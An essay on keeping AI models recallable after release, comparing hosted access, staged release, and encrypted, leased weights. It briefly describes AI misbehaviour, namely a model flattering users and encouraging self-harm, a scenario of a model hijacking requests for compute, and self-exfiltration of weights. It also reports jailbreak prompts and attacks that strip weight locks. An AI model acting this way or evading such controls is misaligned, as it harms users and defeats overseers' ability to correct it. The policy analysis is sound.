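# Keeping AI models recallable after release

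## What recalling an AI model means, and why downloaded copies are hard to recall

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them little by little until the model's output is useful, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but running it afterwards takes much less. A program loads the weights into a processor's memory and uses them to calculate a reply to the user's request. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable machine can run the model, and can also change the weights.

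Developers offer their models to the public in two main ways. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users reach the model through a website or, from their own programs, through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic offers its Claude models this way. In an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, often on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, he says, but an open-weight model is one "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

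*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The difference hardly matters for recall, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

The usual way to alter a downloaded model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as a law firm's contracts or texts in a language the developer neglected. People also merge the weights of several models into one. The result is a derivative model, which its maker can publish and others can modify again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes supply chains with many such stages, often across several countries. Some derivatives exist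 only to remove the original's safeguards, the measures meant to keep a model from giving harmful help.

### Three things people call recall

The word comes from consumer goods, where a manufacturer asks for its faulty cars or toasters back. With AI models people use it for three different acts:

- ending distribution, when the developer takes the weights off the sites that offer them, so that nobody new gets a copy there;
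- stopping held copies, so that the model no longer runs on other people's machines;
- replacing held copies with a corrected version.

EU law distinguishes between ending distribution and stopping copies that people already hold. In *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of definitions from the EU's AI Act, "withdrawal" means any measure aiming to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. "Recall" means any measure aiming to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. These definitions fit downloaded weights poorly. They cover AI systems, and the Act defines general-purpose AI models separately. A measure that aims at one of the results in the recall definition counts as a recall even if every copy keeps running. The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out personal, non-professional use, so it seems to exclude a hobbyist with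 a downloaded model at home.

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, a language model, and deleted it within hours. The team said in a post, reproduced by Android Authority, that it had "accidentally missed" a required step, toxicity testing. Before the deletion, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The missed test does not mean the model was dangerous, but if testing had found a fault, Microsoft could not have fixed the copies people had already downloaded.

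OpenAI was better placed a year later, when outside evaluators found that an updated version of GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Because the model ran on servers the company controlled, this one change both withdrew the faulty version and replaced it. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote, which the company could not have recalled in this way. Since the same company developed both models, the difference comes from the form of release and has little to do with diligence.

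Downloaded copies are hard to recall because running one doesn't involve the developer. The program reads a file on the holder's disk and does arithmetic, which works without a network connection. The developer also has no list of who holds copies. A download count doesn't provide one, because one person may download the same file ten times and another may share a single download with a whole company.

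Derivatives make the search harder. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that somebody may have modified or repackaged a model before an organisation receives it, and they advise checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file matches the published one (Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). An organisation that skips the check may not know whose recall notice applies to its copy. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone which model descends from which. But Casper and colleagues note that tracing these relationships across all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and that the methods do not yet work on merged models.

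Replacing a model takes more work for a holder than deleting it. Someone who has built a derivative has to fetch the corrected weights, repeat the fine-tuning on them and test the result again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that a host can roll out a fix to everyone, while a fix to open weights works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, produced the framework jointly. It also says that a few base models may underlie a large share of applications, so one uncorrected flaw can cause failures in many places at once.

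Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still become much less accessible once companies stop serving it. The largest open-weight models need so much hardware that many people can use them only through a hosting company, and those people lose access when the hosts drop the model. Anyone who has a copy and the hardware to run it can keep using it.

### Why release goes one way

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, while one that only hosts a model can still publish its weights later. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional", and Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Anthropic said in a July 2026 statement that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Its views on openness call for some care because it sells hosted access and competes with open-weight developers, but that isn't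 a concern here because Z.AI, which publishes weights, has put its name to the same claim.

The asymmetry matters most to a developer that does not yet know how dangerous its model is. Suppose it hosts the model for three months while outsiders test it. The public loses three months of whatever good the open weights would have done, but the developer can still decide whether to publish them. If it publishes at once and the testers find a danger in the third month, it can no longer choose to withhold the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then wider access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues offer no equivalent for a model that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous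 after publication. The response then has to come from the wider ecosystem, because the developer cannot undo the release.

These points are not enough to decide whether a given model should be open. Delaying an open release has drawbacks, and a developer will seldom want to recall a model that adds nothing to what people could already get elsewhere.

### Correcting an AI after deployment

Recall also bears on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. One proposal, which supporters think leaves more room for error, is to build AI whose main aim is to follow instructions rather than act on its own conception of human values. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, an essay by a qualified supporter, lists "some corrigibility" among the advantages. Corrigibility means that a system accepts correction, including being switched off,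 and the author thinks it eases the need to get alignment right on the first real try. The essay is about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, but the reasoning would also apply to less capable systems, whose developers could notice a mistake after deployment and correct it.

Much of the essay is about whether the AI would accept correction. A system bent on its last instruction, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to resist a change of goal, because the change would make it fail at that instruction. Recall depends on the correction reaching the AI in the first place. Even a perfectly obedient AI obeys whoever is running it. While the developer hosts the model, the developer can correct every running instance. After an open release, each holder can correct only their own copy, nobody can correct them all, and a holder who likes the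 fault will leave it in.

The essay comes close to this point when it discusses proliferation. It points out that an instruction-following AI is only as safe as the people instructing it, and predicts that the problem will grow as more people control more such systems. I think it follows fairly directly that the case for tolerating imperfect alignment now and fixing it later holds only where someone can still fix it. Hosted models meet that condition, but models with open weights meet it only if some form of recall works.

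### What a 99% recall leaves behind

In a hypothetical case, 100,000 people each hold one copy of a model, and the developer asks all of them to delete or replace it. Even if 99% comply, which would be a remarkable response, 1,000 copies remain.

If the problem is a fault that harms ordinary users, such as a tendency to give wrong advice about drug doses, this nearly solves it. Each copy in use does roughly the same amount of harm, so total harm falls by about 99%.

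Suppose instead that the model can help someone make a biological weapon, and that ten of the 100,000 holders would use it for that. If those ten complied as readily as everybody else, each would have a 1% chance of keeping the copy, and the chance that at least one of them kept it would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, so the recall would help. But they have no reason to comply as readily, because they want the model for the capability the developer is trying to remove. If all ten refuse, they are all among the thousand who still have copies, and the danger is the same as before the recall.

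More generally, if there are *d* such holders and each independently keeps the copy with probability *p*, the chance that at least one still has it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵈ. This chance depends on how likely these particular holders are to comply, not on the overall compliance rate. Even if each of ten holders had a 90% chance of deleting the model (*p* = 0.1, *d* = 10), the chance that at least one kept it would be about 65%. A single remaining copy can then be duplicated many times, as happened with WizardLM 2.

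Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used similar reasoning in the July statement to oppose banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, a measure that would have shielded his company from competition. He argued that the ban would do nothing about misuse, because the bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Many real dangers, such as fraud, fall between the two cases. Each fraudster who gives up the model removes a share of the damage, so a partial recall helps, though less than the 99% suggests. How much it helps depends on whether the harm adds up across holders or a single holder can cause it.

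### Who the holders are

What someone who refuses a recall can do with the model depends on their skill and equipment. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might exploit an open-weight model into four groups. Ordinary users run the model unmodified with existing software and rely on published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Skilled developers have one server's worth of computing power and public tools such as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training a small add-on to the original weights. Professional teams can fine-tune and edit the whole model and build larger systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to the model developer's.

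These groups differ in what they are able to do, and motives vary within each group. A skilled developer, for example, may be sorting a hospital's archive or running a scam. Tse and colleagues put more weight on what passes between the groups than on any one group. An ordinary user does not need to know how to remove a safeguard, because a professional team or a well-resourced actor can remove it and publish the modified model for the user to download.

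The same would hold for a recall mechanism inside the weights. Once one capable team had removed it and shared the result, anyone who looked could find a copy without it. A mechanism that stops every ordinary user on the day of release may therefore stop very few of them a month later. Tse and colleagues point out, however, that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the misuse risk at the frontier among well-resourced actors. There are fewer of these actors, but they are also the best able to defeat a recall.

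### What to ask of a proposal

Anyone proposing a way to keep or regain the ability to recall a model has to answer the same questions. Whose cooperation does the proposal need, for example that of the copy's holder, a chip maker, a hosting platform or a court? What happens if someone refuses to cooperate, and does the damage affect only one copy or spread to others? What do honest users lose under the proposal?

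Honest users could lose from a recall because many of them chose open weights to avoid depending on a supplier. *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an Entrepreneur contributor article, gives the example of a business that has tested a model against hundreds of its own cases. With downloaded weights, the business decides whether to keep that version, replace it or fine-tune it. With a hosted model, the provider's next update can change the output and force the business to test everything again. Any recall method that doesn't need the holder's consent could also be used on this business.

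The simplest way to recall a model is to ask people to delete their copies. This needs every holder to cooperate, because anyone who refuses can keep running the model. Honest users lose only the copies they agree to delete.

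## The case for keeping the weights on the developer's servers

Supporters of hosted access expect developers to miss problems, and they want a developer that discovers a mistake to be able to fix it everywhere the model runs. A developer that never releases the weights doesn't have to ask anyone to delete them. This argument doesn't depend on a hosted model being safer on the day of release.

How often a developer will need to recall a model depends on how good its tests are, and supporters think the tests are poor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Californian group concerned with smarter-than-human AI, commented on open weights at the request of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. MIRI argued that no reliable method exists for ruling out a dangerous capability, even after training has finished. People keep finding better prompts,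 connecting models to other software and fine-tuning them, and any of these can bring out abilities that the developer's tests missed, so a model that looked harmless at release may become dangerous while people are using it. MIRI thought the systems of early 2024 probably could not cause a catastrophe, but it wanted to set a precedent that developers of later systems would publish weights only if confident of causing no significant harm.

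### Using a model without holding it

Much of the theory comes from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Structured access is a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. The controls should prevent harmful use and stop the user from bypassing them by modifying or rebuilding the system. If a developer builds restrictions into a model but publishes the weights, the restrictions offer little protection because users can retrain the model to remove them.

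A model is both a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool for tasks such as writing essays or sorting social media posts. Publishing the weights gives people both. Hosting the model on the developer's servers lets people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Shevlane thinks that publishing most of the information and withholding the dangerous part doesn't work for software, because no amount of information lets a user do only good things with it. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully.

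Hosting also lets a developer restrict use through procedures that are easy to change. Suppose a developer does not want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis. It could remove medical text from the training data, but it must do this before training and cannot easily undo it. Or it could vet its users and turn away those who want to use the model for diagnosis, a rule it can tighten or drop at any time. OpenAI took the second approach with GPT-3, one of its early language models. It allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive cases one by one.

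### What a host can do when something goes wrong

Shevlane wrote mainly about deciding who gets access, while *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is about taking access away. The three worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and drew on the way companies respond to computer break-ins. Their scheme excludes open models because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" on them.

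**Closing or limiting accounts** does the least damage, since most users notice nothing. If one customer is using the model to design a pathogen, the developer can disable that account. It can also keep a list of trusted customers, such as emergency services, who stay connected when it cuts off everybody else. Capping requests falls between these two measures. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit after a long period of safe use. Users discover that the higher limit makes autonomous agents practical, and somebody uses such agents to destabilise a small country's government. Without changing the weights, the company restores the old limit for everyone except certain safety-critical customers, and the agents stall again.

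**Disabling a function** keeps the rest of the model in service. The developer can switch off web browsing, stop customers from fine-tuning, shorten the text the model can take into account at once, or filter its answers for content such as viral genome sequences. Removing the ability itself takes longer, because the developer must train the model further and then test whether the repair has broken something else. O'Brien and colleagues therefore treat containment as a separate step, in which filters and account blocks give the developer time to make the repair.

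**Rolling back** replaces the current version with an earlier one. This keeps the service running for most customers, although software built around the newer model may stop working. It also helps only if the older version lacks the fault. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a model hijacks other users' requests to get itself more computing power, and the company refuses to bring back earlier models until it has checked whether they would do the same.

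Withdrawing the model can mean taking it off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, or destroying the files. The developer may also promise not to bring it back without an independent review. Everyone who relies on the model loses access to it, so O'Brien and colleagues want customers in safety-critical work to have a fallback ready, such as an older model, ordinary software or a person.

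None of this works unless someone notices the problem and has the authority to act. In the hijacking scenario, which begins at one in the morning, an automatic rule cuts off most users when more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. The leader of the security team then shuts the model down without waking the chief executive. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up, lists continuous logging and agreed thresholds among the things a developer needs beforehand. Some customers dislike logging because it records what they do.

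All four levers act on the model and don't affect answers it has already given. O'Brien and colleagues say that if a user has already received and circulated a pathogen design, containment of that incident has failed. The developer can still stop the model from giving one to other users.

### Withdrawals that have happened

Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that produced toxic output, in 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made things up, in three days. O'Brien and colleagues, who report these times, caution that neither model had been out long enough for other products to depend on it. They expect companies to hesitate more as customers build on their models, especially if less careful competitors could win those customers.

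Rolling back a model is easier than withdrawing it, because the developer can restore an earlier version instead of leaving users with a faulty product or none. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and reversed it within days.

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 completely in June 2026 after an order from the US government. It had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June directing it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.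 A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and Anthropic had shut off both models for all customers by the next day (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

Anthropic cut off Americans too, although the letter did not demand a shutdown for everybody. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A host can limit a correction to particular users only if it can identify them. O'Brien and colleagues had noticed a milder form of this problem, in which a host can easily identify its paying customers but has more trouble identifying people who reach the model through somebody else's app.

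The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified some software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer best known for open-weight models, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the suspension took very little capability away from attackers, who could use the other models while Fable was off.

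During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks suspect ones. By the company's figures, it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026)). Fortune (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that the two sides worked on Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Users got the model back on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days, though the government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June.

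Supporters of hosting can fairly call this a technical success. A company took about a day to withdraw a model that it said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and later restored it with a correction that no user had to install. The case is weaker evidence that the recall made anyone safer. Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass shouldn't justify recalling a commercial model, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

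### Release in stages

Some developers host a model first and publish the weights later. Z.AI, for example, released GLM-5.3 to vetted partners, then through an API, and then as open weights. Tse and colleagues recommend this for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions.

Z.AI could have withdrawn the model from the partners by ending their access. Once it opened the API, it had all the controls that O'Brien and colleagues describe. It lost the ability to recall the model only when it published the weights.

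For recall, the order of the release stages matters less than whether anyone receives the weights. Tse and colleagues also suggest "controlled download for approved users", but this has the same problem as open release, because each approved user holds a copy that the developer can recall only by asking or by enforcing a contract. OpenAI staged its release of GPT-2 by size, publishing smaller models before larger ones. Shevlane doesn't count this as structured access, since OpenAI gave up control of each model as it published it. Staging let OpenAI hold back the largest model for a while, but it could not recall the smaller models it had already published.

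A quiet period on the API is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people are using the model with its safeguards on and the developer monitoring its use. After publication, anybody can remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues say that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced team could extract from it through fine-tuning, and that developers should test this before releasing weights. Three uneventful months on an API provide little evidence of what such a team could extract, so someone has to attack the weights directly while the developer can still withhold them.

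Governments have started asking for staged releases too. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI received a request around the time of the Fable suspension to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI could comply because it had not published the weights.

### Copies the developer does not control

A developer can correct a hosted model everywhere at once only while it controls every server that holds a copy, and somebody might steal the weights. MIRI lists two leaks as precedents, Meta's LLaMA-1 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose weights somebody posted anonymously through a link on 4chan. The LLaMA leak is poor evidence about hosting, because Meta had already been giving copies to researchers who applied for them. It does support Shevlane's point that people who receive a file may pass it on.

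To reduce the risk of theft, MIRI proposes keeping the weights in as few places as possible. Each place can then have stronger security, and fewer people have legitimate access that they could abuse. Theft from a well-guarded server would still be the worst way for recall to fail, because whoever held the stolen copy would certainly ignore a recall.

A stolen model can also help attackers get past the safeguards on a hosted one. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, someone leaks the weights of one company's model, and users run it to produce attacks that get past the filters on a stronger hosted model. The host can't patch the holes fast enough, so it takes its model offline for everyone, including trusted customers, because attackers might break into their accounts. It then uses a copy of the leaked model to train better defences before going back online. The scenario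 requires no new technology beyond more capable models.

An AI system might also steal its own weights by copying them to a machine where its developer can't monitor it. MIRI and O'Brien and colleagues both discuss this possibility, known as self-exfiltration. In 2024 MIRI thought existing systems were probably incapable of it. If a model did this, its developer would lose the ability to shut it down when the developer most wanted to.

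Distillation copies a model without access to its weights. Somebody sends the model many requests, collects the answers and trains a new model to imitate them. Shevlane says a host can hinder this by limiting how many requests each user may send. The limit works only if the host can tell its users apart. If each account may send 500 requests a day, somebody with 1,000 accounts can collect 15 million answers in a month. A lower limit would slow them down, but would also get in the way of an honest business that sends thousands of requests a day.

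Distillation, which trains a new model on the hosted model's answers, does not recover the original weights, and the copy may perform worse on tasks the copier's requests did not cover. The host can also cut off the copier's accounts once it notices them, which a developer that has published its weights cannot do. But any model the copier has already trained will keep running after the original is withdrawn, and its owner may leave out the safeguards or publish its weights. Hosting therefore protects the original weights better than it protects the model's abilities, and the gap widens as the host sells more answers.

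Partner companies are a more ordinary gap in the developer's control. A developer may let a cloud company run its model, and O'Brien and colleagues mention that such partners sometimes have the weights. They recommend contracts that oblige partners to carry out the developer's corrections, along with a record of who has full access to the model and where it runs. Without the record, a developer could order a shutdown and miss a server. When Fable came back, Anthropic restored its own services first and said it would re-enable access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. This was about the easiest case, because the partners were large and had contracts, and a government order backed the shutdown request. A small supplier in another country might be slower to comply, or might refuse.

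Cloud companies can also help. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large deployments, including those of open-weight models, run on cloud companies' machines. If the police or a regulator could trace an incident to one of these companies, that company could identify who was running the dangerous model and switch it off, even when the developer could not. The company couldn't switch off a copy on someone's own hardware.

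### What researchers, small developers and users give up

Supporters of hosting concede that it has drawbacks. MIRI acknowledges that open weights let far more outside researchers study how models work and how to make them safer, and considers this a reason to make current models more open. For more capable models, it wants other arrangements that would let this research continue.

Shevlane describes ways to give outsiders deeper access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A researcher might write a program that analyses the model's internal workings and send it to the developer, who would run it and return the results. Trusted researchers could get deeper access if they promised not to share details that would help someone rebuild the model. Customers could fine-tune a model on the developer's servers after the developer had vetted the change. These arrangements could recover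 part of what makes open models useful, but how much depends on how far developers are willing to go. Tse and colleagues, whose co-author Z.AI publishes weights, note that some research needs direct access to a model's parameters, which an API alone does not provide. A researcher who has to submit each experiment for approval will also run fewer of them, and may avoid the ones that would embarrass the developer.

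Many university laboratories also can't afford to host a model for the public. Shevlane suggests a central organisation that would host models for many developers and employ experts to decide who gets access to what. A laboratory could then let others use its model without publishing the weights, but one organisation would control access to many models.

Critics object that keeping the weights on developers' servers gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies can set the rules for access, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Shevlane also argues that publishing a model spreads less power than people assume. Each user can do as they like with the model but has no say over what anyone else does with it, and those who gain most may already be powerful. For example, making handcuffs widely available did not give everyone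 the power to arrest people, and an employee can't start using AI surveillance software on the boss.

The replies show that open release is no substitute for collective control, but not that whoever controls a hosted model will use that power well. Shevlane hoped that a host could refuse service to governments that wanted AI for political repression. In the Fable case, a government ordered the host to cut off the foreign public, and Anthropic complained that the order had come without a transparent statutory process. A company can also retire a hosted model just because it has stopped making money.

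Some users can't use a model hosted by the developer. Shevlane gives the example of self-driving cars, which can't count on an internet connection, and Tse and colleagues mention organisations whose sensitive data has to stay on their own premises. Shevlane calls applying structured access on machines the developer doesn't own "an uphill struggle", although he describes attempts at it, such as licence keys that expire and weights that work only with a secret key stored in special hardware.

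## The case for weights that run only with a current permission

Some users can't send their data to a developer's servers. A hospital that must keep patient records in the building, for example, needs a model that runs on its own machines. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the developer's choice as either hosting the model, which exposes users' private data, or publishing the weights, which gives up control.

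A middle position tries to avoid that choice by letting the hospital download the weights and run them itself, but only while it has a current permission, called a lease. The lease expires after, say, a week unless the developer renews it. If the developer finds a dangerous fault, it stops renewing leases, and every copy stops working within a week.

The ten would-be weapon makers in the earlier example could then no longer keep a working model just by refusing to delete it. They would have to break the lock or get a copy from someone who had broken it.

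Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that wide release with checks in the hardware would be safer than restricting access. Gomes cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offer the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI models usually run on. In other countries, Gomes expects restrictions to push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unsupervised copies. Gomes admits that most existing chips lack the functions needed for the checks and will stay in use for years.

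### Locks made only of software

The cheapest lock would work on any computer. Yang and colleagues give a formal definition of what such a lock has to do. A weight release scheme consists of five algorithms:

- Train turns a dataset into weights, *W*.
- Run takes *W* and an input *x* and produces an output.
- KGen generates a secret key for the developer and a public key for users, though some schemes need no keys.
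- Release uses the secret key to turn *W* into the version the developer publishes, *W′*.
- Run′ takes the public key, *W′* and *x* and produces an output.

The scheme is correct if Run′ on the published weights always gives the same output as Run on the original weights, within a small tolerance for the randomness in model outputs.

Yang and colleagues then define three security properties as games against an adversary who holds *W′* and the public key. In the first game, the scheme is secure if the adversary has only a negligible chance of reconstructing *W*. This is a weak guarantee, since an adversary may be able to misuse a model without recovering the exact weights.

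The second property applies to schemes that make Run′ slow so that a free version of the model is less useful than the paid one. The adversary wins by getting the right output with less computation than Run′ uses. Rounding the published weights to make them run faster would count as an attack. Yang and colleagues limit the adversary to less computation than Run′ uses, because with more, anyone could distil the slow model into a fast one.

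In the third game, the adversary sees two different sets of weights trained on the same data and a published version made from one of them, and must identify which set it was made from. If the adversary answers correctly with probability *p*, the score is 2|*p* − ½|. Guessing at random scores 0, and always answering correctly scores 1. A secure scheme keeps every efficient adversary's score close to 0, so *W′* reveals almost nothing about *W*.

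An attacker who can reconstruct the original weights wins the first game and also the other two, because they can run the weights at full speed and compare them with two candidates to see which matches. TaylorMLP was designed to slow unauthorised use by up to eight times, but it failed when Yang and colleagues recovered over 99% of the weights it concealed in each of six models, for at most 22 cents of computing.

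The failure matters for recall because a developer can't easily replace a broken lock. Yang and colleagues point out that a model already published in a broken format stays exposed even if the developer uses a better format for the next one.

None of the three properties involves time, so a scheme could satisfy them all and still let a user run *W′* forever. To support recall, Run′ would also need to take a permission with an expiry date as input, and fail once that date had passed. On an ordinary computer, the owner could easily get round this. Run′ gets its inputs, including the date, from the computer, so the owner could set the clock back and reuse an expired permission, or edit the program to skip the check. The developer could prevent this by doing part of the calculation on its own server for every request, but then the model would no longer run offline.

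Some software locks do protect a copy that reaches the wrong person. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, remove a small set of especially important weights from a model and use them as its key. An image classifier with 100 categories worked normally with the key but was right only 1.02% of the time without it, about the same as guessing. The owner can also fine-tune the model by changing only the weights in the key, and so can correct it by sending users a small file instead of the whole network. But a user who has received the key can put the missing weights back and keep the complete model. Wang and colleagues rely on trusted hardware to store and release the key.

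### Why the owner of a machine can read the weights

Encryption protects a model's weights while they are stored on disk. To run the model, the processor has to multiply the weights by numbers that represent the user's request, and with ordinary encryption it has to decrypt them first. The decrypted weights are then in the computer's memory, where anyone with full control of the machine can read them.

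In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) loaded two image models and a small language model on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer whose main processor and AI accelerator share memory. Naskar then looked up where the weights were in memory and copied them. The copies matched the originals byte for byte. Naskar needed administrator rights, which an owner has anyway, but didn't have to exploit a software flaw.

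Homomorphic encryption avoids the problem by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, but it is far too slow for large models. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that one pass through a fully encrypted model with about 100 million weights takes several minutes. A language model makes roughly one pass for each word or piece of a word it writes. At three minutes a pass, a 100-word answer would take at least five hours, and today's leading models have thousands of times as many weights.

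The one practical option left is to decrypt the weights in a part of the machine that its owner can't read. A trusted execution environment, a part of a processor built for this purpose, keeps its code and data secret even from the computer's administrator. It also has to withstand an owner who can open the case and attack the chip.

### Encrypting the weights and releasing the key

Zhu and colleagues designed CryptoTensors, a file format that handles the first stages. It extends Safetensors, a common format for publishing weights. The developer encrypts each block of weights with its own random key, then encrypts all those keys with a single master key. Anyone can download and copy the file, but nobody can use the weights without the master key. The developer also includes the conditions for receiving that key in the file, and signs them so that any change to them can be detected.

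When a user opens the model, the loading program gathers evidence about the machine. This may include an attestation report, which identifies the software the machine is running. To produce it, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A remote server can check the signature and confirm that a genuine chip is running exactly that software. If the owner has altered the software to save the unencrypted weights to disk, the fingerprint will be different.

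The loading program sends the evidence to a server called a key broker. The broker checks the developer's signature and compares the evidence with the conditions in the file. If both checks pass, it sends the master key and the program decrypts the weights. In tests on six models with up to 32 billion weights, loading took several times longer, but the loaded models generated text at nearly their normal speed.

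CryptoTensors has two weaknesses as a way to recall models. The program decrypts each block once and keeps the plain copy in memory, so a running model continues even if the broker refuses all later requests. The format also doesn't require a trusted execution environment. If the broker gives the key to an ordinary program, the owner can read the weights from memory, as Naskar did. To be able to recall the model, a developer would have to write a condition that releases the key only to protected hardware.

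Such hardware exists for large models. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes NVIDIA's H100 as the first GPU with this kind of protection. It also reports that a 2024 playbook from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recommended decrypting weights only inside a verified environment.

Naskar proposes Tessera, a version for phones and other small devices. Nobody has yet built it in silicon. The manufacturer fuses a private key into each chip. The developer encrypts the model with a random key, then encrypts that key so that only one chip can decrypt it, and only for one approved app. A secure part of the chip decrypts the key and passes it to a decryption engine between the memory and the accelerator. The engine decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time as the accelerator requests them, so the plain weights never enter the shared memory that Naskar had copied.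 Naskar estimates that this barely slows the model.

### Turning a key into a lease

Tessera and CryptoTensors both control who can start a model, but neither describes a way to take that permission back. A Tessera user keeps the locked key on the device and can use it to load the model for as long as the chip works.

To create a lease, the developer would attach an expiry date to the key. When the date passed, the trusted hardware would have to erase the key and the plain weights, and refuse to open the same locked key again. Tessera already has dedicated hardware that wipes the weights from the accelerator's memory and clears the key from the decryption engine when the operating system switches the accelerator to a different program. The same circuit could erase them when a lease ran out.

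The hardware would also need a clock that the owner can't set. Even that isn't enough if the owner can save the state of the protected software on the first day and restore it on the eighth. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists clocks, protected memory and counters that only go up among the components of such systems. Gomes describes Keyfort, a research prototype that uses about 750 lines of code to add a trusted clock and protection against restoring old states to one kind of trusted execution environment.

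To renew the permission, the user's machine would repeat the attestation by sending a new report. The report would include a random number the server has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse an old one. The server would check that the chip is genuine, the software is an approved version, and the developer hasn't withdrawn the model, and would then send a later expiry date. The hospital's records and its staff's questions to the model wouldn't have to leave the building.

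To revoke the model, the developer tells the server to stop renewing leases. The developer can do this for one customer, for a chip whose protection somebody has broken, or for everyone with a particular version. It can also replace the revoked copies by giving the same users the key to a corrected version. If Microsoft had leased the weights of WizardLM 2, the people who uploaded it again would have shared an encrypted file, and no copy would have run after its lease expired.

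A lease server checks machines, though, and a machine's signature doesn't show who is using it. A developer told to cut off only foreign users, as Anthropic was, would have to cut off everyone unless it had checked each customer's nationality.

### How long a lease should last

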